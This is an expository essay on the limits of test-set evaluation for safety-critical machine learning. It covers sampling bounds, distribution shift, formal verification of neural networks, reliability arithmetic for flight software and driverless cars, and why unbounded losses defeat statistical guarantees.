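# The limits of test sets for safety-critical machine learning, and guarantees from logic and formal verification

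## What does a test-set score measure?

Machine learning is a way of making software by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. To build a program that recognises road signs, engineers collect thousands of labelled photographs and let an algorithm adjust the numbers inside a model, usually a neural network, until its outputs mostly match the labels. Engineers mostly can't read the resulting rules, so they test the finished model on photographs held back from training and report the share it gets right.

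The practice of scoring models on unseen data is older than the current boom in machine learning. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) trace its spread to DARPA, the US military research agency. DARPA had spent years funding machine vision and translation projects that made grand promises, and it needed a way to tell whether they worked. In the late 1980s it settled on concrete tasks, public training data and a score on data the builders had not seen.

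A system is *safety-critical* if its failure can kill, injure or do comparable harm. Engineers who build such systems can also use *formal verification*, which proves mathematically that a system meets a written requirement for every input in a stated set. A score on photographs held back for testing is much weaker evidence than such a proof, though it is a good measurement.

### A sample average

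Write x for an input (a photograph) and y for the right answer (the sign it shows). The *input distribution* D describes how such pairs turn up where the model will work: how often stop signs appear, how often in rain, how often half behind a branch. Nobody sees D directly. A *loss* ℓ is a number saying how bad an answer is, and the simplest version is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The *expected loss* of a model f, also called its *risk*, is the average over everything D can produce:

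$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

The *training set* is the collection of examples that the algorithm fits. The *test set* is a finite collection of n examples that the engineers keep out of training, and the score is the average loss on those:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

With the 0-or-1 loss, the average loss on a test set is the share of wrong answers, and accuracy is one minus that share. A test score, like an opinion poll result, is a sample average that estimates an expectation.

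Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error of this estimate for n independent draws with losses between 0 and some maximum B. The chance that the score differs from the true risk by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2nt²/B²). For 10,000 test images and B = 1, the score is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true risk with 95% confidence. The bound does not depend on the network's size or training method, which helps explain why test sets became the dominant way to evaluate models.

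### What has to hold for the estimate to be good

A test-set score estimates how well a model will perform in use only if certain conditions hold. The first is that the test inputs are drawn independently from the distribution the model will meet in use. Ten frames of one sign filmed from one passing car are not ten independent draws. The test inputs can also come from the wrong distribution, as a real road-sign classifier shows.

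*Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (Postovan and Erașcu, 2023) studies traffic-sign classifiers whose internal numbers are mostly restricted to +1 and −1, so that they fit on small devices in cars. The networks were trained on German signs in 43 classes. The best one scored 96.45% on German test images, 88.17% on Belgian ones and 81.50% on Chinese ones. Unfamiliar categories do not explain the drop, because the same authors' earlier paper, *Architecturing Binarized Neural Networks for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023), had removed every foreign class with no German counterpart, leaving 1,818 Belgian and 1,590 Chinese images. Sampling noise doesn't explain it either, since Hoeffding's inequality allows an error of about 3.4 points on 1,590 images and the gap between the German and Chinese scores is 15. The German score was a good estimate of the risk on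 German signs but not on Chinese ones. It was also an unsafe guide to which model to pick, because a second network did slightly worse on the German signs (95.28%) but better on the Chinese ones (83.90%).

The meaning of a test-set score depends on which population of questions it is supposed to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions ("benchmark accuracy") from accuracy over the wider population of similar questions ("generalized accuracy"). An estimate of generalized accuracy needs a wider error margin because it has to allow for which questions happened to be picked. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, points out that two language models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

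The second condition is that nobody used the test set to choose the model. In *The reusable holdout*, Hardt (2015) recalls a cartoon in which scientists test one colour of jelly bean after another for a link with acne until some colour passes the significance test. Picking the model with the best test score can mislead in the same way. If 100 programs answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions by flipping coins, the best will typically get a little over 60% right, even though its true accuracy is 50%.

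Keeping test data secret stops test questions from leaking into training sets. In July 2026 NIST announced a programme that scores models on data their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. But the scores still reveal information about the test data. Allouah and Duchi (2026) explain in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that once developers choose models in response to test scores, the models are no longer independent of the test set, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies directly, even if the test set is hidden.

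How much this matters in practice is less clear. Allouah and Duchi cite some reassuring evidence. When researchers rebuilt well-known vision test sets from fresh data, absolute accuracy shifted but models mostly kept their relative progress, and a study of over a hundred Kaggle machine-learning competitions found little severe overfitting. Allouah and Duchi then deliberately attacked four language-model benchmarks. They submitted thousands of random rules for passing each question to one of two models, and combined the rules by majority vote using the leaderboard's feedback. When the leaderboard revealed per-task results for every entry that no earlier entry had matched on all tasks, the combined entry ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials on average. When it revealed only new records in the overall score, the figure was 49%. Whether ordinary development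 ever does anything this damaging remains open. The reassuring evidence is weaker for safety, though, because a stable ranking doesn't establish the absolute failure rate.

The third condition is that losses have a known maximum, B in the formula. Counting each wrong answer as a loss of 1 satisfies this automatically. But actual harm may have no known maximum, and without B the inequality gives no bound.

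### Three numbers for one classifier

Round the German result to 965 right answers and 35 wrong ones in 1,000 photographs. The average error is 3.5%. At least two other numbers matter to anyone relying on the classifier, and the test score determines neither. (The figures for attacks and harm below are invented to show the arithmetic.)

Suppose someone may alter each photograph slightly before the classifier receives it. The *perturbation set* is the collection of altered versions they are allowed to use. For the road signs, Postovan and Erașcu let every colour value in the image move by at most ε, with ε set to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15. An input chosen or altered on purpose to make a model fail is an *adversarial example*. Now count a photograph as a success only if the classifier gets it right under every permitted alteration. If 400 of the 965 have even one alteration that flips the answer, this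 stricter score, the *robust accuracy*, is 56.5%, while ordinary accuracy stays at 96.5%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the quantity down by putting a maximum inside the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} \ell(f(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

Here S is the set of allowed changes δ. The expression still averages over photographs, but each photograph contributes its worst case.

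Even without an attacker, accuracy doesn't measure how much harm the errors do. Suppose reading a limit of 70 as 80 does 1 unit of harm and reading a stop sign as "priority road" does 10,000. If all 35 errors in the 1,000 test images are of the mild kind, the average harm is 0.035 units per sign. If one of them is instead a misread stop sign, the average rises to 10.034, nearly 300 times as much, with accuracy unchanged. If the stop-sign error occurs once in 10,000 signs, about nine in ten test sets of 1,000 images will contain no instance of it, even though it adds 1 unit per sign to the expected harm.

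Somebody also has to decide the harm figures, which don't come from the photographs and depend on where the system is used. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the example of a robot that spills water, which is a nuisance in a laboratory but more serious in the home of a person who needs assistance.

### Tests, specifications and proofs

A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must or must never do. One specification for the sign classifier is *local robustness*, which requires that every image whose colour values all lie within ε of those in a given photograph x get the same label as x. *Testing* means running the system on particular inputs and observing what happens. An input on which the specification fails is a *counterexample*. Seshia, a computer scientist who works on formal methods, describes verification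 as asking whether system S, running in environment E, satisfies specification φ, and answering either yes with a proof or no with a counterexample.

A test shows how a model behaves only on the input that was tested. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels holds 12,288 colour values. If each value can go up one level, go down one level or stay the same, the number of variants has 5,863 digits, which is far too many to test.

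A proof avoids the counting by reasoning about the whole set at once. As a toy example, suppose the classifier's score for "stop" minus its score for the runner-up is 3 + a/2 − 2b, where a and b are two brightness changes, each between −1 and 1. The smallest possible difference is 3 − 1/2 − 2 = 1/2. This is above zero, so "stop" scores higher for all of the infinitely many pairs (a, b). Real networks are far harder to bound, but proofs about them use the same logic.

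A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved, and *complete* if it settles every question given enough time. The developers of PyRAT, a French verifier, claim both for one common type of network in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Other tools give up completeness for speed. Given the expression 1 + 2a − 2a, with a between −1 and 1, such a tool may bound the two terms in a separately, get a lower bound of 1 − 2 − 2 = −3 and return "unknown", although the expression always equals 1. That is annoying but harmless. Giving up soundness is more serious, because the tool may then declare a false property proved. SobolBox, an entrant in the same competition, is really a test. It samples inputs cleverly and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation, a verdict its developer labels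 "high-confidence but unsound".

The competition's scoring rules reflect the difference. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 150. When two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must produce its counterexample, since anyone can check it by running the network. A false "proved" is harder to catch, so the organisers include problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, where any claim of a proof probably means a bug in the verifier. Such bugs do occur. Postovan and Erașcu report that when the road-sign problems entered the 2023 competition, the winning tool answered 39 of the 45 and drew penalties on three, for wrong answers or missing counterexamples.

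Those 45 problems also show how small a "stated set" can be. They use three photographs for each of three networks, at five values of ε. Proofs of all 45 would cover an enormous number of images, but those images would all be near-copies of at most nine photographs.

### How the problem reached machine learning

*The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) in effect classifies evaluations by whether they test or verify a model, and by whether they cover naturally occurring inputs or anything an attacker might send. Ordinary test sets test a model on natural inputs. Statistical learning theory offers a sort of verification for those inputs, but its guarantees are often so conservative that engineers don't use them. Running known attacks against a model tests it on adversarial inputs. Security requires verification on adversarial inputs, but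 Goodfellow and Papernot wrote that "so far we only know how to test." Finding n failing inputs shows that at least n exist, while security requires an upper limit on how many there are.

They also had doubts about verification. The first system for neural networks, from 2010, handled fewer than a dozen hidden units, and newer ones checked only small neighbourhoods around chosen inputs. Nobody can list in advance all the inputs whose neighbourhoods should be checked. The size of the neighbourhoods was also somewhat arbitrary. Researchers kept them small so that people would agree everything inside had the same label, but the true region of inputs that still show a stop sign is surely bigger and oddly shaped. Nine years later, the road-sign problems still have both limitations.

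*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, by Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues at DeepMind (2019), uses the programmer's definition of a bug, which is any behaviour inconsistent with the specification. By this definition, a model can do well on its training and test sets and still be full of bugs. In the paper's example, a classifier correctly labelled a photograph of a sloth with over 99% confidence, then labelled it a race car just as confidently after changes of at most 0.0078 per pixel.

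They proposed three lines of work. *Adversarial testing* searches for the worst inputs instead of sampling typical ones. In minutes, it found failures that random testing would have taken days to find or would have missed. For example, navigation agents that matched human performance on average never reached the goal in some surprisingly simple mazes. But a search that finds no failures may just have been too weak, and many image classifiers that had looked robust scored essentially 0% under stronger attacks. *Robust learning* trains the model to satisfy the specification. *Formal verification* proves that the model satisfies it, and the team's own method was sound but incomplete.

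All three assume that a specification exists, and the DeepMind team listed writing specifications among the unsolved problems. Some requirements are easy to state, such as a limit on how far an output may move. Requirements about meaning are hard to state because, as *Science of Safe AI* observes, they typically have no analytical form. Nobody has a formula for "this photograph shows a stop sign", which is why many proofs about image classifiers start from a photograph that a person has already labelled.

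## How many failure-free tests show that a failure is rare?

Suppose the road-sign classifier labels all 10,000 test photographs correctly. Its measured failure rate is zero, but its true rate is almost certainly higher. The engineers can work out how high the true rate could be without the tests having exposed it.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the system fails on one test. If the tests are independent, the chance of passing all n of them is (1−p)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a clean record unlikely, and the usual convention is to reject any p that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The highest p that survives solves

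$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1−p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1−p) is nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the *rule of three*. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

With 10,000 failure-free tests, the limit is about 3 failures in 10,000. Hoeffding's inequality would only rule out failure rates above about 1.2%, because it also has to cover much noisier scores near 50%. But even at 3 failures in 10,000, a system that makes a million decisions a day would fail 300 times daily. Making the limit ten times lower always takes ten times as many failure-free tests, so getting it down to one failure a day takes 3 million, and one failure a year takes about 1.1 billion.

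The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above 3/n would have had at most a 5% chance of passing all n tests. This is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the system's failure rate is at most 3/n, but that chance also depends on how plausible a low failure rate was before the tests.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, tabulated the rule for engineers who assess software under IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard. The most demanding row of their tables is a failure rate below one in 100 million per hour, which requires 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years. They wrote the note partly because assessors kept meeting developers who wanted to "put in the numbers" from their operating logs and get a safety level. Their conditions for doing so include detecting every failure with no false alarms. For the sign classifier,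 this means that all 10,000 labels must be correct. The rule also treats all failures alike, regardless of harm, and assumes that nobody is choosing inputs to cause failures.

### How rare does a failure have to be?

The number of tests needed depends on how many times people will use the system. If each use fails with probability p, the chance of T uses without a failure is (1−p)ᵀ. In *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, Bertolino and Strigini (1998) calculated this chance for three hypothetical systems over their whole working lives.

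| System | Lifetime uses | No failure, if p is 1 in 1,000 | No failure, if p is 1 in 10 million | No failure, if p is 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency shutdown in one nuclear plant | 60 | 94% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Flight-critical system in 400 airliners | 3.6 million | about 0 | 70% | 99.6% |
| Critical system in a million cars | 3 billion | about 0 | about 0 | 5% |

US aviation rules require that catastrophic equipment failures be "not anticipated to occur" in the operational life of all aircraft of a type. Bertolino and Strigini tried reading this as a chance of less than 10%. For a system to have a 90% chance of surviving T uses, its probability of failure per use, p, must be about 0.105/T. By the rule of three, showing that p is this low takes 3/p failure-free tests, or about 28T. The system therefore has to run without failure for about 28 times its intended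 working life. This is about 1,700 simulated emergencies for the nuclear plant, which is feasible, and about 100 million flights for the airliners.

In 1993 two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made the same point for flight software. Software doesn't wear out, so a program is simply right or wrong on any given input, and failures look random only because the outside world supplies the inputs at random. If K inputs arrive per hour and each triggers a failure with probability p, the chance of failure within t hours is

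$$P(t) = 1-(1-p)^{Kt} \approx 1-e^{-Ktp}$$

Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour mission. A flight-control program handles about ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in a mission, so p has to be below about 3 in a million billion. A system that only just meets the target fails once in 10 billion hours on average. Butler and Finelli calculated how long a tester would wait, on average, to see that one failure:

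| Copies running at once | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They added that test budgets rarely allow for more than ten copies. The table also understates the testing needed, because a single failure gives a very poor estimate of a rate. By the rule of three, 95% confidence would take three times as long as the table shows, with no failures.

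Developers usually fix the bugs they find and test again, so the program improves during testing. *Reliability-growth models* fit a curve to this improvement and extrapolate it. Butler and Finelli tried one on data from an earlier experiment, in which the failure rate of one program fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But each remaining bug is rarer than the last, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the trend continues far beyond the data, which nobody can check.

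Butler and Finelli also rejected the usual remedy for hardware faults, which is to run several versions and let them vote. The reliability calculation for such a system is valid only if separately written programs fail independently, and they argued that experiments can't establish this at such low failure rates.

They allowed one exception, for systems that receive few inputs, because the expected test time depends on how many inputs the system handles in a mission and how long each takes to test. If a test takes a tenth of a second and the system receives only one input an hour, the expected test time falls from 1.1 million years to 32 years. At one input a day it is 16 months, and at one a month it is 16 days. They thought few real systems would benefit, because systems with infrequent inputs usually need longer for each run and somebody has to check every answer.

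An image classifier does not easily fit this exception. A computer can run it on thousands of pictures a second, but getting fresh, independent pictures with correct labels is slow. At ten seconds of human labour per label, labelling the 3 million photographs needed to show "at most one failure a day" would take over 8,000 hours.

### Adding what engineers already know

Before putting an aircraft or a car into service, engineers consider its test results along with how it was designed, what they have verified about it and how similar systems have performed. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor can express this other knowledge as a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and update it as test results come in.

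In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London examined how much failure-free testing can support a claim of reliability. They found that an assessor who starts with no opinion and sees t hours without failure should expect only about a 50% chance of another t hours without failure. In the simplest version of their model, an assessor who already believed the median time to failure was b hours will believe it is b + t hours after the test. To claim a median of a million hours after 1,000 hours of testing, the assessor must therefore already have believed it was 999,000 hours. The test has added almost nothing, so the claim is only as good as whatever supported the original belief.

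The prior is also hard to write down. An engineer may be able to defend the statement "I am 90% confident that we met our target" but not a complete probability curve over every possible failure rate. When tests find few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the parts of the curve that the engineer chose without justification.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* deals with this second problem. The assessor states only what they can defend, and the method considers every prior that fits and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to self-driving cars. Suppose a company aims for a death rate ε that is one hundredth of the human rate, and has confidence θ before road testing that it succeeded. It now wants confidence c that the death rate is below some limit p,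 such as the human rate. If the test miles include no deaths, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly on ε and the rest just above p, where a bad car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. The number of miles needed is then

$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{c/(1-c)}{\theta/(1-\theta)}\right)$$

The fraction inside the logarithm is the odds the company needs divided by the odds it starts with. For 95% confidence, it needs odds of 19 to 1. If θ is 90%, it starts at 9 to 1, so the driving only has to improve the odds by a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. If θ is 10%, it starts at 1 to 9, so the factor is 171 and the company needs 476 million miles. The classical calculation, which uses no prior, gives 275 million miles.

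So strong prior evidence can cut the testing to a quarter. But Littlewood and Strigini's objection still applies. If θ were 95%, the formula would require no driving at all, whether or not the 95% was justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on simulation, on the track record of similar systems and on verification of the car's simpler safety subsystems, such as one that stops it safely without machine learning. Bertolino and Strigini had discussed a stronger kind of prior evidence, the probability that a program contains no dangerous faults at all. If that probability is 90%, the program has at least a 90% chance of surviving any number of uses. They thought such a claim plausible for very simple programs, or for specific kinds of failure that a formal proof excludes. It is not plausible for driving software as a whole, because, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly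 Correlated Tests* (2022) points out, that software relies on imperfect machine learning to do a complex task.

Zhao and colleagues found that after one death, with θ still at 90%, the method requires 3.9 billion miles to show a rate of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, while a standard Bayesian calculation with a flat prior requires 1.15 billion.

The most conservative prior for one question isn't the most conservative for another, and Zhao and colleagues showed that reusing it produces errors on the optimistic side. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) found a similar problem with logs that don't distinguish between types of failure. Trying to use such a log cautiously can still lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. The paper considers a monitor that either allows a car's planned move or intervenes.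 In its example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log records only "four failures", the assessor doesn't know how many were dangerous.

### What 271 million driverless miles settle

The best-known version of this arithmetic for cars is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the US research institute RAND of how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so by the rule of three a fleet needs 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

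For death rates, that case requires the fewest miles, because it assumes no deaths. Estimating a death rate like the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths expected over that distance. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the hundred cars. Injuries are about seventy times more common than deaths, so the same 20% improvement could be shown in 161 million miles. Google's test fleet had covered 1.3 million miles at the time, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety".

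Google's project became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis in five US urban areas and publishes their crash record. Through June 2026, the taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance on similar streets. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences, except for the last row, which applies the national death rate used by Kalra and Paddock.

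| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 |
| Crash in which any airbag deploys | about 437 | about 80 |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 |
| Deaths alone | about 3 | no separate figure |

In the first three rows, Waymo's count is far below the number expected for human drivers. Even for serious injuries, three crashes are compatible at 95% confidence with an underlying average of at most about nine, compared with 58 for human drivers. The comparison depends on some choices. For example, Waymo raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the expected number of injury crashes for human drivers would be about 700, still nearly four times Waymo's.

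It is reasonable to consider the question of injuries settled for the places and conditions in which these taxis drive. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison, and its cities get no appreciable snow. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that the taxis are safer than a sober, attentive driver. Some types of crash are also unresolved. Waymo had about nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against an expected 13, but the difference is not statistically significant.

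It is still unclear whether the fleet's death rate is lower than the national rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a death, and the fleet has driven 271 million, so even a perfect record would fall just short. Waymo says that it hasn't driven enough to detect a significant difference in fatalities, and it counts them together with serious injuries. The national rate is also only a rough comparison, because it covers freeways, trucks and motorcycles.

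The 11 billion miles are needed to detect an improvement of only 20%, and a larger improvement would take fewer miles to detect. If the taxis reduce deaths by 80%, about as much as they reduce injury crashes, they would probably cause two or fewer deaths in 580 million miles, where human drivers would cause about six. That would be enough to show at 95% confidence that the taxis do better. Waymo has said it drives over 4 million miles a week, and at that pace it would reach 580 million miles about a year and a half after June 2026. Measuring the death rate precisely would still take decades.

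### New software, new cities

These calculations all assume one system with one failure rate, but Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software and hardware. The company pools them because splitting the record would leave too few crashes in each part for a useful comparison, and it notes that researchers do the same when they study technologies such as automatic braking. Pooling is fine for measuring the service's effect on road safety so far, but it gives weaker evidence about the newest software, which Waymo judges by a separate internal process before release.

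Suppose one version drives 4 million miles a week for eight weeks before the next replaces it, covering 32 million miles. Human drivers would have about 120 injury crashes over that distance, so a serious deterioration would show up in the injury figures. But 32 million miles without a death only puts an upper bound on the death rate of about 9 per 100 million miles, more than eight times the human average.

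*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) considers it probably infeasible with machine learning to use any data from earlier versions, including the miles they drove, because nobody can explain the models well enough to say what changed. Retraining a network to fix one fault can alter its behaviour on inputs unrelated to that fault.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much testing a new software version needs, depending on how confident the company is that it is at least as safe as the old one. Suppose version A has driven the 69 million miles it needed to show a death rate no worse than the human one. If the company is certain that version B is at least as safe as A, B needs no further testing. If it is 99% confident, B needs 19 million miles. If it is 80% confident, B needs 170 million, more than A did. B can need more miles than A because the company started with 90% confidence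 that A met a very strict target, but has only a fairly weak belief that B is no worse than A. The same figures apply if the company moves unchanged software to a new city.

Even a change in conditions that looks trivial can matter. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the future inputs must follow the same distribution as the recorded ones, "Not merely similar; but identical." Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The operating records don't contain that combination because the supplier didn't consider maintenance relevant. If the new customer's equipment occasionally produces it, the software will occasionally fail, even though the new inputs differ from the recorded ones in only one respect. In another case, developers assured assessors that their program didn't depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and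 the program soon stopped working properly. No amount of failure-free operation with a good GPS signal would have revealed the dependence.

Strictly applied, a requirement for identical conditions would rule out almost all past driving as evidence, because roads and traffic never repeat exactly. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) observe that assessors tend either to reuse the old record in full or to discard it. They propose giving it partial weight within the conservative Bayesian method, though someone still has to justify that weight.

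Another approach is to limit the possible damage while the evidence is still thin. Salako and Muhammad describe a scheme by Bishop and colleagues called "confidence bootstrapping". The operator starts with a limited deployment and calculates a conservative estimate of the chance of getting through the next stretch without a failure. As the system covers more miles without a failure, the estimate rises and the operator can extend the deployment.

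## Can a finite sample bound the expected harm when a single loss has no upper limit?

Failure-free tests can bound how often a system fails. Expected harm also depends on how much damage each failure does, and for many systems nobody can name the worst case. Without a limit on the damage from a single failure, no number of tests can bound the expected harm. Engineers have to make an assumption about the worst losses, and they can't check it with the same tests.

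### The margin grows with the worst loss

Suppose every loss lies between 0 and B. Hoeffding's inequality has a one-sided form for people who only worry about underestimating the risk. With probability at least 1−δ,

$$R(f) \le \hat{R}(f) + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For n = 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.012·B, where B is the largest possible loss. That is small enough for an error rate, where B is 1. But if the worst error is misreading a stop sign, with a loss of 10,000 units, the margin is about 122 units per sign, while the average harm in a test set with only mild errors was 0.035 units. Raising B tenfold raises the margin tenfold, and restoring the original margin then takes 100 times as many test examples.

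If all n tests were harmless, the rule of three gives a tighter limit on the expected harm, 3/n times B. When B and n are both 10,000, the limit is 3 units instead of 122. But it is still proportional to B.

### A catastrophe that the tests miss

Take any system and add one event to it, with a probability of 1 in 100,000 and a cost of 100 million units. The event adds 1,000 units to the expected loss. The chance that 10,000 independent tests all miss it is

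$$(1-0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 90\%$$

If the catastrophe does not occur during testing, the test record looks the same as that of a system in which it cannot occur. The textbook 95% confidence interval, the average plus or minus about two standard errors, is then a narrow range around the ordinary losses. The interval can contain the true expected loss only when the catastrophe occurs during testing, so it does so about 10% of the time, not 95%.

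A million tests would almost certainly reveal this event. But they would have about a 90% chance of missing an event with a probability of 1 in 10 million and a loss of 10 billion units, which also adds 1,000 units to the expected harm. As long as the loss has no upper limit, there is always a rarer event with a larger loss that adds just as much.

### The Bahadur–Savage theorem

Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that a cleverer formula can't fix this. Their theorem covers any collection of distributions that meets three conditions: every distribution in it has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of at least one of them, and mixing any two gives another member of the collection. For any bounded quantity that depends on the sample, such as whether a statistical test raises an alarm (1 or 0), the lowest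 and highest limits of its expected value are the same over all the distributions with mean 5 as over all those with mean 5 million. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, points out that the sample can't effectively separate two candidate means even if one of them is known to be correct. Letting the tester decide when to stop as results come in doesn't help either.

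Harm is never negative, so it doesn't meet the condition that every real number is the mean of some allowed distribution. The part of the result that matters for safety still holds, and the hidden catastrophe is enough to prove it. Suppose a rule turns n observed losses into a number U that is at least as high as the true expected loss with 95% probability, whatever the distribution. Let F be the loss distribution of a harmless system and M any large number. Build a second distribution G that draws from F with probability 1−p and otherwise produces a single loss large enough to push the mean of G above M.

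Since the rule works for G, it can give an answer below M at most 5% of the time on samples from G. But with probability (1−p)ⁿ, a sample from G is just a sample from F. Therefore

$$P_F(U<M) \le \frac{P_G(U<M)}{(1-p)^n} \le \frac{0.05}{(1-p)^n}$$

The argument works for every p above zero, however small, so the chance of an answer below M is at most 5% for the harmless system too. Since M can be any finite number, the rule must answer "infinity" at least 95% of the time, even for a system that never causes harm.

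The same construction settles which statements tests can support when losses are non-negative and have no cap:

| Statement based on n tests | Possible without further assumptions? |
|---|---|
| "With 95% confidence, the expected harm is at most U" | No, unless U is nearly always infinite |
| "The expected harm is below 10", with at most a 5% chance of wrongly approving a system | No, because the test would approve safe systems at most 5% of the time too |
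| "Our estimate of the expected harm is off by at most this much on average" | No |
| "With 95% confidence, the expected harm is at least A" | Yes |
| "With 95% confidence, at most 3 uses in 10,000 do more harm than the worst test did" | Yes, after 10,000 tests |

A lower limit is possible because engineers can count every loss above 100 as exactly 100. The altered losses have a cap, so Hoeffding's inequality applies, and their mean can't exceed the true one. So tests can show that a system is too harmful on average, but they can't show that it is harmless enough. (In Bahadur and Savage's original setting, where outcomes can be gains as well as losses, a hidden windfall rules out lower limits too.)

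The law of large numbers still holds. For any one distribution with a finite mean, the sample average approaches that mean as testing continues. But the number of tests needed to get close to the mean depends on the distribution, and no number is enough for all of them.

### What an assumption buys

When losses have no upper limit, the weakest common assumption is that their standard deviation is at most a known value σ. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average of 10,000 losses is then within 0.045σ of the true mean with 95% confidence. The margin widens as the required confidence rises, and for a one-in-a-million chance of error it is 10σ, which is too wide to be useful.

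An estimator called *median-of-means* does much better there. It splits the sample into k equal groups, averages each group and reports the median of those averages. By Chebyshev's inequality, each group's average has at least a 75% chance of being within 2σ√(k/n) of the true mean. The median can be outside that margin only if at least half the group averages are, and the chance of this is at most e^(−k/8). Reducing that bound to one in a million takes 111 groups, and with 10,000 losses the margin is then about 0.21σ instead of 10σ.

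For the hidden catastrophe, σ is about 316,000, so even the plain average has a 95% margin of about 14,000 units. That margin is valid, since it covers the 1,000 units the event adds to the expected harm, but calculating it requires knowing σ. An engineer who estimated σ from a sample without the catastrophe would get a far smaller number. Median-of-means is also an odd tool for safety if used without its margin, because a few extreme values barely affect it, and here those values account for most of the harm.

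These guarantees apply to one fixed model. Training picks a model from a huge family, so learning theorists want bounds that hold for every member of the family at once. *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* (Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri, 2013) proved such bounds for losses without a cap, assuming that the average of ℓ^α is bounded for some α above 1. *Relative Deviation Margin Bounds* (2020) improved on them under a similar assumption. *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* (2026) bounded the risk of non-negative losses for α between 1 and 2, where the variance may be infinite. At α = 2, its bound has the same form as the classical one for capped losses, with a limit on the average squared loss in place of the cap.

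If the average of ℓ^α is at most M, an event with probability q and loss L must satisfy qL^α ≤ M. With α = 2, making the loss ten times as large cuts the event's maximum probability by a factor of 100, so the most it can add to the expected harm falls to a tenth. With α = 1.1, the maximum probability falls by a factor of only about 13, and the most the event can add falls by only about a fifth. The assumption therefore rules out events whose loss is too large for their probability, such as those in the hidden-catastrophe construction.

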